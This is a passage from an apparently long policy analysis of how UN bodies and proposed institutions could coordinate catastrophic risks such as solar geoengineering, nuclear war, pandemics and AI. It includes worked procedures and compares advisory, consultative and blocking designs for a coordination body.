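The three chemicals and waste treaties went further than liaison. They have shared an executive secretary since 2011, and their members have held their main meetings together since 2013. The Food and Agriculture Organization still runs part of the Rotterdam Convention's secretariat. A review that members considered in 2017 was broadly favourable. The result is encouraging but limited, because it is easier to show that shared staff and joint meetings improve administration than that they reduce pollution.

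Joint administration also can't remove a real trade-off. The Stockholm Convention's members agreed in 2009 to let countries recycle some products containing banned flame retardants, under exemptions lasting until 2030 at the latest. Recycling cuts waste but can carry the chemicals into new goods. A shared secretariat helps specialists in waste and toxic chemicals examine such a choice together. The subjects of these treaties also overlap, and many of the same ministries send delegates to all three, which are advantages that catastrophic risks lack.

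UNDRR covers the widest range of hazards. It supports the Sendai Framework, a voluntary agreement for 2015–2030 that covers natural, technological, environmental and biological hazards. But the definitions the General Assembly endorsed in 2017 exclude armed conflict from human-made hazards, so the framework does not cover the risk of nuclear war. UNDRR can still study such dangers, and its survey of escalating hazards included them, but it has much less authority to tell a government that its disaster policy might make war more likely.

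The 2023 midterm review of the Sendai Framework found that countries were progressing too slowly to meet its goals. That is mainly a judgement on governments, which decide what to build and where. It is weak evidence of whether UNDRR handles trade-offs well, because the framework's seven targets measure things such as deaths, economic losses and access to early warnings, and a country could improve on all seven while increasing a danger that none of them covers.

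### The largest joint assessment so far

The best example of experts comparing responses across several problems is the "nexus" assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity. The assessment covers biodiversity, water, food, health and climate change. A team of 165 experts from 57 countries prepared it over three years, and IPBES member governments approved it in December 2024.

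The experts reviewed existing research, first examining 186 scenarios from 52 studies. Each scenario projected how at least three of the five subjects would interact, mostly up to 2050 or 2100. The experts grouped the scenarios by what society prioritizes. Putting food first improved production and nutrition but harmed biodiversity, water and the climate. In scenarios that prioritized the climate, cutting emissions could harm biodiversity and food supplies, because energy crops and new forests compete for land. The scenarios with the broadest benefits combined sustainable production and consumption with protecting and restoring ecosystems and cutting pollution.

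The experts then judged 71 response options by their effects on all five subjects. Many had broadly positive effects. Examples include restoring mangroves and other carbon-rich ecosystems, and managing wildlife and land to reduce the spread of disease from animals to people. Others needed more care. Dams and offshore wind farms, for example, supply low-carbon power but can damage rivers or marine life if governments put them in the wrong place.

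The assessment includes an example of a risk-superior option from rural Senegal, where invasive water plants shelter snails that carry the parasite behind bilharzia, a disease people catch in infested water. Clearing the plants reduced infections in children by 32%, gave villagers better access to fresh water and brought them new income. A health ministry looking only for medicines might not have found this option.

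The assessment is strong evidence that a large group of specialists can compare many policies against several goals and get governments to accept the result. But its ratings summarise effects that vary greatly from place to place, and governments still have to decide what to do when an option helps one goal and harms another. The five subjects also have much in common physically, and researchers can measure how much land a forest takes from farming or how much water a crop uses.

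Nuclear war and advanced AI were not among the five subjects, so the experts did not judge whether an option would make either more dangerous. A low-carbon energy policy could therefore score well even if it spread the ability to enrich uranium. Adding a column for nuclear risk would be easy, but the experts would have far less research to draw on when filling it in.

### From an Emergency Platform to a request for ideas

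The UN has also considered how to coordinate after a catastrophe begins. In a March 2023 policy brief, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an *Emergency Platform*, a set of procedures for bringing together governments, UN agencies, companies and others during a "complex global shock", such as a pandemic, major climate disaster, cyberattack or event in outer space. He asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene the platform when a shock was large enough. The platform would last for a limited period and would not be a new permanent institution.

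The standing authority was the most important part, because it would have let the Secretary-General act without waiting for a negotiation. It also worried some governments, which feared that the platform would bypass them or duplicate the work of existing bodies. The Pact for the Future, which the Assembly adopted in September 2024, left out the standing authority. Member states instead asked the Secretary-General to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response, "within existing authorities" and in consultation with them. They added that armed conflict does not by itself count as a complex global shock.

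As of late 2026, the platform still appears to be only a proposal. Even in its original form, it would have done little to prevent risk-risk trade-offs, because it would have started work only after a shock. It could have helped with trade-offs that arise during a response. For example, if governments closed their borders in a pandemic, food agencies could have used it to warn them promptly about shortages abroad.

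### Two panels and the gap between them

The UN General Assembly has recently created two scientific panels on catastrophic dangers, one on AI and one on the effects of nuclear war. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) and *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) define the panels' work as follows.

| | AI panel | Nuclear war panel |
|---|---|---|
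| Members | 40 | 21 |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI | Physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war |
| Main limit | Non-military matters only | Covers what follows a war, not what causes one |
| Output | A summary report every year, which may not prescribe policy | One comprehensive report, for 2027 |
| Must it weigh effects on other risks? | No | No |

Both panels may still examine some links between risks. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) discussed how the skills that let an AI system find and repair software flaws also help attackers exploit them. It also warned that advanced models might help private actors spread biological threats. The panel concentrated on the risks it thought most pressing and did not try to cover every risk. It described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who can act now on thin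 evidence or wait until it may be too late. Most trade-offs between catastrophic risks present the same dilemma.

The nuclear panel's remit includes effects on the climate, farming, public health and the world economy over days, weeks and decades. Its seven research areas, listed in UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, range from atmospheric science to applied economics. The panel can commission studies and modelling, so it could ask scientists to simulate what would happen if a nuclear war stopped a stratospheric aerosol injection programme, a combination that Tang and Kemp found nobody had modelled. Better estimates of smoke and crop failure would also help test Baum's limit of 50 weapons.

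Neither panel is well placed to study the conflict between restraining AI and avoiding nuclear war. The AI panel covers only non-military subjects, which excludes AI in nuclear command and missile strikes on data centres. The nuclear panel can estimate how many people would die in a war that began with a strike on a data centre, but nobody has asked it to estimate how likely such a strike is.

The gap has a political explanation. Limiting the AI panel to civilian uses kept military programmes outside its remit. The nuclear panel met resistance from nuclear powers even though its task is narrow and scientific. Reaching Critical Will's *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024) reports that 144 states supported it in committee, while France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against. China voted in favour and the United States abstained. A mandate to examine whether each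 country's nuclear policy made war more likely would probably have met more opposition.

Scientific advice also has to reach people who can use it. *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), from Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with weapons, calls for a parallel effort to bring the nuclear panel's findings into policy. The AI panel's annual reports go to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet for at most two days a year. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will discuss the panel's next report in New York in May 2027. The Assembly could ask the two panels for a joint study, but it would have to widen at least one panel's mandate to cover the military questions.

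### Cuts and a vacancy

These bodies work in an organisation that is short of money. In March 2025 Guterres launched UN80, a programme to find savings, review the tasks that member states have given the UN and consider mergers. The Assembly approved a regular budget of about $3.45 billion for 2026, down from about $3.72 billion in 2025. Guterres had proposed cutting about 2,700 posts, nearly a fifth of those funded by the regular budget.

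The cuts could help or hurt coordination. Merged offices might more easily see how their programmes interfere with one another, as experience with the chemicals treaties suggests. But an agency that has lost staff will probably protect its main task first, and checking for harm to another agency's task is easy to postpone. Both new panels face this pressure. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the AI panel within existing resources, and the nuclear panel relies on volunteer members and, in part, on voluntary contributions.

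UN80's review of mandates also found that the UN Secretariat issued 1,100 reports in 2024, and that one in five reports got fewer than 1,000 downloads. Downloads are a crude measure, since a report can matter if a few negotiators read it closely. Still, an analysis of a trade-off is unlikely to change much unless a particular body has to respond to it.

In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including IPBES, the International Law Commission and the CEB. The last two have no member states, so leaving them means ending American participation and support. The CEB can still meet, but it will have less influence over a country that has rejected its work.

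Secretary-General Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and the Security Council had not agreed on a successor by 4 December (Arab News, *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*, 2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth informal vote, with eleven votes for and four against, according to the Greek news site Enikos. A candidate needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, so her lead may not be enough. The UN Charter doesn't specify what happens if the Council fails to agree (Massoud, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*, 2026).

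The choice of the next Secretary-General matters for coordination because the Secretary-General chairs the CEB, recommends members for the AI panel and appoints those of the nuclear panel. The Emergency Platform and UN80 were Guterres's initiatives, and a successor could revive the Platform or redirect UN80. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?* lists internal reform among the critical challenges facing his successor.

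## What a UN coordination body could do: designs, a worked procedure and objections

Rhodes and Kemp suggested a coordination body for catastrophic risks but did not design one. Others have since made more detailed proposals, mostly for foresight or emergencies. These would help governments anticipate a danger or respond to it, but would not necessarily warn them that their response was increasing another danger.

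### Proposals since 2021

In June 2021 about 200 academics, diplomats, scientists and foresight specialists asked Secretary-General Guterres to support a feasibility study for a UN Office on Strategic Threats. The Millennium Project's *200 leaders call for new UN Office to coordinate global research* (2021) contains their letter and a memo on what the office would do. The office would coordinate research on threats to human survival, including engineered germs, uncontrolled AI, nuclear escalation and a weakening of the Earth's magnetic field. It would also study "synergies among potential future threats", which covers how dangers combine but not how a remedy for one might worsen another. The memo does not specify the office's powers, members or budget, as one might expect in a request for a feasibility study.

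Guterres received the letter on 2 September 2021 and asked his planning staff to meet the think tank's chair. Di Berardo (2022), in *Updates on the Open Letter to the UN Secretary-General*, reports the organisers' view that the main part of their proposal was now in *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres's plan for reforming the UN. That is only partly right, because the plan included foresight but not the proposed office. The plan came out about a week after the letter arrived, so the letter probably did little to shape it.

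The UN report *Our Common Agenda* (2021) proposed two measures on major risks. One was a Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report every five years, drawing on outside experts and on existing work such as the International Monetary Fund's early warning exercise. The other was the Emergency Platform, which in this first version would start automatically in a large enough crisis.

The first risk report appeared in July 2025, according to IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*. In the risk report, the United Nations concedes that international institutions often deal with risks in isolation. Survey respondents named weak governance or coordination as a barrier 1,568 times, more often than any other barrier, and inadequate funding 640 times. These answers suggest that respondents want better coordination, although the survey had no question on whether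 a new body would provide it. Guterres promised a second report by December 2026.

*The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)* (Bressler and Alstott, 2023) proposes a panel under the UN that would deal only with risks that could cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation. Of the proposals for a coordination body, it comes closest to addressing trade-offs between risks. According to the online version, *The Intergovernmental Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks*, volunteer experts would review published research in five-year cycles, compare risks on the same terms and examine how they interact. They would also assess ways of reducing each risk, so they could easily add a section on how each remedy affects the other risks.

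Each participating country would have one delegate, and a policy recommendation would need the support of 90% of delegates. If all 193 UN members took part, it would take at least 20 to block a recommendation. Scientific findings would need less support, so the panel could still publish evidence that many governments disliked.

| Proposal | Powers | Members | Money | Does it cover trade-offs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
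| Office on Strategic Threats | None specified | None specified | Feasibility study first | Not explicitly |
| Global Risk Report | Informs member states | UN staff and outside experts | Draws on existing UN units | No, foresight only |
| Emergency Platform | Brings leaders together | Chosen for each crisis | Left to its terms of reference | Only those that arise during a crisis |
| Panel on catastrophic risks | Makes recommendations | One delegate per country, plus experts | Mostly volunteer labour | It could, when it assesses remedies |

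A much more ambitious idea is to rewrite the UN Charter. In a review of the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report, Augusto Lopez-Claros and John Miller of the Global Governance Forum call for a conference under Article 109, the Charter's procedure for a general review. Their organisation has published a draft "Second United Nations Charter" meant to make cooperation enforceable. However, all five permanent members of the Security Council must ratify any change made under Article 109, so it can't be used to remove their veto without their consent.

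### Scattered bodies or a single authority

Wiener and colleagues describe three ways to govern a technology that affects many risks. Under *uncoordinated* governance, separate institutions act independently and may leave gaps. Under *coordinated* governance, they remain separate but share information, cover gaps and deal with side effects together. *Comprehensive* governance puts one regulator or oversight body in charge of all the risks.

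Solar geoengineering is among the least coordinated cases. The ozone treaties might cover any damage it does to the ozone layer, and a treaty on cross-border air pollution might cover any acid rain it causes. The UNFCCC calls for impact assessments of measures to limit climate change but has no comparable provision for reflecting sunlight.

A comprehensive regulator could weigh all the effects together. But states would need years to create one, it would concentrate power, and any mistake it made would apply everywhere. Wiener and colleagues therefore prefer to start by improving coordination among existing institutions, which would be quicker and would use the expertise and legal authority those institutions already have. Speed matters because the main safeguards need to be in place before anyone starts injecting particles. Wiener and colleagues cite American biotechnology regulation, which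 several agencies have handled under a "Coordinated Framework" for four decades. This shows that such an arrangement can last, though those agencies all belong to one government.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, examine the same choice for AI using the history of other regimes. They cite HFCs as an example of the problems that arise when no central body can settle a conflict between environmental treaties. The case is good evidence that such conflicts can take a long time to resolve, but weaker evidence that a central body is needed, since the members of an existing treaty eventually fixed the problem themselves.

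Cihon and colleagues cite the World Trade Organization as an example of a strong central body, because negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaching its rules. The same example suggests that a coordination body dominated by one regime could discourage useful action in another.

Central bodies are also slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a round of tariff cuts, while the round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months. States also have to choose between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators gave the Paris Agreement few legal obligations so that an American president could join without Senate approval, but the United States still withdrew.

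A single office would save small states the cost of attending many meetings, but it would also let lobbyists concentrate on one body. With several forums, a government or campaign blocked in one can try another. Campaigners against landmines won a ban this way, but rich countries also used the tactic to move talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another, and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of poorer countries.

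Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, because states would find it hard to replace. For now, they recommend monitoring whether regimes contradict one another, cooperate, and fill gaps without being told to. They suggest that the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination (CEB) could regularly review the results. The same monitoring would work for catastrophic risks generally, and would help show how common conflicts between regimes are before anyone pays for a larger body.

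Wiener and colleagues recommend two first steps on solar geoengineering. One is a series of international assessments that cover political as well as physical dangers and compare several techniques under different assumptions about emissions and international relations. The other is a shared monitoring system that would look for preparations for an injection, measure the effects of any that took place, and help determine whether it had caused a particular drought or flood. A coalition of important countries could start both without waiting for everyone to agree.

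They call these "no regrets" measures, useful to both supporters and opponents. The claim is convincing for monitoring, since an opponent of injection has good reason to want early warning of a secret programme. It is less convincing for assessments, because people who think research makes use more likely may object to a permanent programme of study.

### A planned injection programme, step by step

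Suppose several countries plan to inject enough particles to hide 0.4°C of warming for fifty years. The illustrative procedure below combines Wiener and colleagues' suggestions with lessons from the ozone treaties. No UN body has adopted it.

| Step | What happens | UN bodies with a stake |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The countries describe the programme, and monitors look for undeclared ones | World Meteorological Organization (WMO) |
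| Screening | The coordination body lists the other risks that the programme could change | UNEP, WHO, Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), UN Office for Disarmament Affairs |
| Joint assessment | Experts estimate the important effects together | IPCC, WMO, the ozone treaties' scientific panel, WHO, FAO |
| Search for a risk-superior option | Experts compare the plan with alternatives | UNFCCC, UNEP |
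| Referral | The coordination body sends each question to those who can decide it | Members of the ozone treaties and the UNFCCC, Security Council, General Assembly |
| Review | Experts compare the results with the forecasts | WMO, UNEP, General Assembly |

**Notice.** No treaty sets up a notice system for solar geoengineering, so at first the body would have to rely on voluntary declarations and on monitoring. It would have few countries to monitor for a large, rapid programme. Wiener and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Horton, Smith and Keith, which found that only ten countries have the technical ability to carry one out in the near term. Only the United States and China could do so over other countries' opposition, and they would also be the hardest to compel to give notice. More countries could carry out a smaller or slower programme, which would also be harder to detect.

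**Screening.** The staff would list the side effects that could change the decision. They could probably leave out a sudden halt, since Parker and Irvine's calculations suggest that a programme offsetting 0.4°C of warming could stop without a termination shock. They would have to add it back if the countries planned to expand the programme later.

War would stay on the list. Harding and colleagues' central estimate is that 0.4°C of cooling would save about 8 million lives over fifty years. A rise of less than one percentage point in the chance of a war that killed a tenth of humanity would cancel that benefit. So even without knowing the actual rise, screening staff could tell that experts needed to examine the risk of war.

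**Joint assessment.** Wiener and colleagues suggest that the WMO, or a connected body such as the IPCC, coordinate the science. The assessment would also need health and food agencies, and specialists in conflict, whom climate panels don't usually include. The experts should compare the programme with realistic alternatives, following McLaren's rule of comparing good cases with good cases and bad cases with bad cases.

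The obvious objection is delay. The joint report on ozone and climate took three years, and a government suffering deadly heatwaves may not wait that long. Regular assessments would help, because the experts would only have to update an existing study when a notice arrived. The ozone treaties' scientific panel has begun some of this work, including a chapter on stratospheric aerosol injection in its 2022 assessment. The coordination body could also set a deadline of, say, twelve months and publish whatever the experts had established by then.

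Governments may also try to influence the findings or reject them for political reasons. A reader of the online proposal for a catastrophic risk panel warned that copying the IPCC could make other risks as divisive as climate change, especially among voters who resent international experts. The reply was that the IPCC had not caused that division, and that IPBES, the similar panel on biodiversity, had avoided it. The reader answered that IPBES had done so only because few American voters care about biodiversity. The United States later withdrew from IPBES despite the panel's low profile.

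Bressler and Alstott's design offers a partial defence. Experts would report disagreement openly instead of seeking consensus. Delegates would endorse the science and the policy advice separately, so a government could reject the advice without disputing the rainfall estimates. Experts from countries likely to lose rain should also help write the assessment, since those countries have the most reason to distrust it.

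**Search for a risk-superior option.** Faster cuts in methane would be a strong candidate, because methane traps a lot of heat but lasts only about a decade in the air. UNEP estimated in 2021 that cutting human-caused methane emissions by 45% within the decade would avoid nearly 0.3°C of warming by the 2040s and prevent about 260,000 early deaths a year by reducing ground-level ozone. These cuts would provide three quarters of the planned cooling without having to keep adding particles, though a later start would delay the benefit. If the countries still wanted to inject particles, the experts could look at a smaller programme with a fixed end date.

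Some substitutes would only exchange one set of risks for another. A sunshade in space would avoid acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, but Wiener and colleagues warn that countries might compete for the few suitable orbital positions, and that a broken sunshade would take longer and cost more to replace than a fleet of aircraft.

**Referral.** HFCs were comparatively easy to refer because the members of one treaty could write a rule that solved the problem. For injection, the ozone treaties' members could deal with harm to the ozone layer, and the UNFCCC's members could ask the countries for deeper emissions cuts, but neither group has a mandate to approve or forbid the programme. The General Assembly could debate the whole plan but only make recommendations. The Security Council could impose a binding decision if it found a threat to peace and no permanent member used its veto.

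Wiener and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable institution is hard to find. The Climate Overshoot Commission, a group of former leaders that recommended a moratorium on solar geoengineering in 2023, did not name one either. A coordination body could at least require a written reply from every institution it referred a question to, so that governments could see which questions no institution had accepted.

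**Review.** If the programme went ahead, the WMO's members could measure the particles and their effects, and an expert group could compare the measurements with the forecasts every two years. The participating countries should agree beforehand which results would lead them to reduce injection, such as a specified loss of ozone, because after a drought they would have a strong incentive to deny that the programme was responsible.

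### The same steps for a nuclear threat

Suppose a nuclear-armed state plans to threaten nuclear retaliation against biological attacks more explicitly than before. It hopes to prevent an engineered pandemic, but the threat could make nuclear war more likely.

The first step of the procedure is difficult because no treaty obliges the state to report the plan. An NPT member without nuclear weapons must give the IAEA design information about a new enrichment plant, but nuclear-armed states have no comparable duty to describe when they would use their weapons. In 2010 the NPT's members encouraged, but did not require, the five recognised nuclear powers to report regularly on their arsenals and policies. India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the treaty, and North Korea says it has withdrawn. The coordination body could begin with the doctrine that some governments publish, but targeting plans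 are secret.

Screening would still be fairly easy, because anyone who read the published threat could see that it might affect both biological attack and nuclear war. Secrecy does the most damage to the joint assessment. Whether such a threat does net harm depends heavily on how likely the state would be to retaliate after an attack. That likelihood depends on secret plans and a leader's state of mind, so even the best outside experts might be unable to estimate it.

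The UN's new panel on nuclear war could estimate how many people would die, and the WHO could estimate the spread of a disease. Neither is responsible for estimating how likely a president is to retaliate. A government could give selected experts secret information, but other governments would have to take the experts' conclusions on trust.

The search for a risk-superior option would work much better. Faster outbreak detection, stockpiles of protective equipment and quicker vaccine production would make a biological attack less deadly without threatening anyone, and would also help in natural pandemics. Better investigation would also reduce the danger of retaliating against the wrong country. The Secretary-General can already investigate an alleged use of biological weapons without the Security Council's approval, though investigators need the country's permission to enter. Experts can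 recommend strengthening that system without seeing war plans.

Referral to the Security Council fails here too, because its five permanent members are the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, and each could veto a resolution against its own policy. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Conclusion* lists the Council among the institutions that can't act because of political gridlock, weak enforcement and lack of money. Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member uses its veto, which can embarrass the government but doesn't overturn the veto.

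The Assembly can also ask the International Court of Justice for advice, as it did on nuclear weapons. In 1996 the court advised that using or threatening to use them would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. Nuclear-armed states continued to rely on deterrence.

A later review would have little to measure. If no biological attack happened, that might be because the threat worked or because nobody had planned one. The government could also change its plans in secret.

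These failures apply to some nuclear questions more than others. If a country without nuclear weapons wanted to build its first reactors, IAEA safeguards would already provide some notice, and experts could compare fuel supply arrangements and other sources of electricity. A coordination body would probably achieve more by starting with cases like this than by trying to supervise the nuclear powers' military doctrine.

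### Advice, a duty to consult or a power to block

A coordination body could have three levels of authority. Past cases help to show what each would change.

| Authority | Likely effect on the HFC conflict | Likely effect on a nuclear threat | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory office | An earlier warning, which states could ignore | Public analysis without access to secret plans | Nobody acts on its reports |
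| Duty to consult | An earlier joint study | Little, unless nuclear-armed states accept the duty | Opponents use consultation to cause delay |
| Power to block | Could have stopped the switch to HFCs | None, because the nuclear powers would refuse it | One mistake affects every country |

An **advisory office** would be cheap. In 2019 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons spent about €140,000 per member of staff. At that rate an office of 20 people would cost €2.8 million a year, less than 0.1% of the UN's regular budget for 2026. But the UN has been cutting thousands of posts, so even a small office would have to compete with other programmes for money. It would also need help from experts at other agencies, and their time would add to the cost.

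States could limit duplication by placing the office in the CEB's secretariat and having it use existing scientific panels. The office would need its own staff only to compare one regime's plans with another's, the task existing bodies most often leave undone. It could hold its discussions during meetings that governments already attend, so poorer countries would not have to send another delegation. The CEB is a practical place for the office, but the United States has withdrawn its support and several relevant treaty bodies are not members.

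A **duty to consult** would require a UN agency or the members of a treaty to ask other affected bodies for their views before adopting an important measure, and to reply in writing. The Stockholm Convention provides a precedent, as its members regularly consult the WHO on whether countries still need DDT. The General Assembly could impose the duty on the UN Secretariat, but specialised agencies and treaty members would have to adopt it themselves. It would cover national governments only if they agreed.

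In the case of HFCs, immediate consultation could have brought the joint study forward by as much as five years, since states recognised HFCs as greenhouse gases in 1997 but did not request the study until 2002. Consultation would not have settled who had to cut first or who would pay, and those questions took most of the time until the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

A rival could also use consultation to stall a measure it disliked. Limiting consultation to 90 days and one round of questions would reduce this problem. The measure could then go ahead with the objections attached. Emergencies would need an exception, because a health agency should not have to wait 90 days before responding to an epidemic. The other bodies could comment afterwards.

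A **power to block** looks like the strongest design, but it also makes the body's errors most harmful. Suppose the body reviews 100 measures, 20 of which would do more harm than good. If it judges each measure correctly 80% of the time, it blocks 16 of the harmful ones and 16 of the 80 useful ones, so half of the measures it blocks would have helped. An advisory office with the same accuracy would make the same mistakes, but governments could check its reasoning and proceed anyway. They could also ignore its correct warnings, so a power to block may still be worth the errors if the harmful measures are catastrophic and the useful ones are minor.

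An official in 1990 who considered only that HFCs trap heat might have made such an error by blocking them. That would have prolonged the use of CFCs, which trap far more heat and also destroy ozone. A body that compared the two would have allowed the switch to HFCs, and one that also considered other substitutes might have found something better than either.

A power to block would also deter the states whose membership matters most from joining, since few would let an international office stop a military or energy programme. If the body were strong enough to enforce its decisions against them, it would raise the same concern about concentrated power that AI enforcement already does.

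The most practical design is therefore a small advisory office, combined with a duty to consult for UN agencies and any treaty members willing to accept it. It could start with measures in climate, health and civil nuclear energy, where scientists can share most of the evidence. Cihon and colleagues mention sunset clauses, which end an arrangement on a set date unless its members renew it. If the office had a five-year term, its members could review which measures had changed after consultation and close it if none had.
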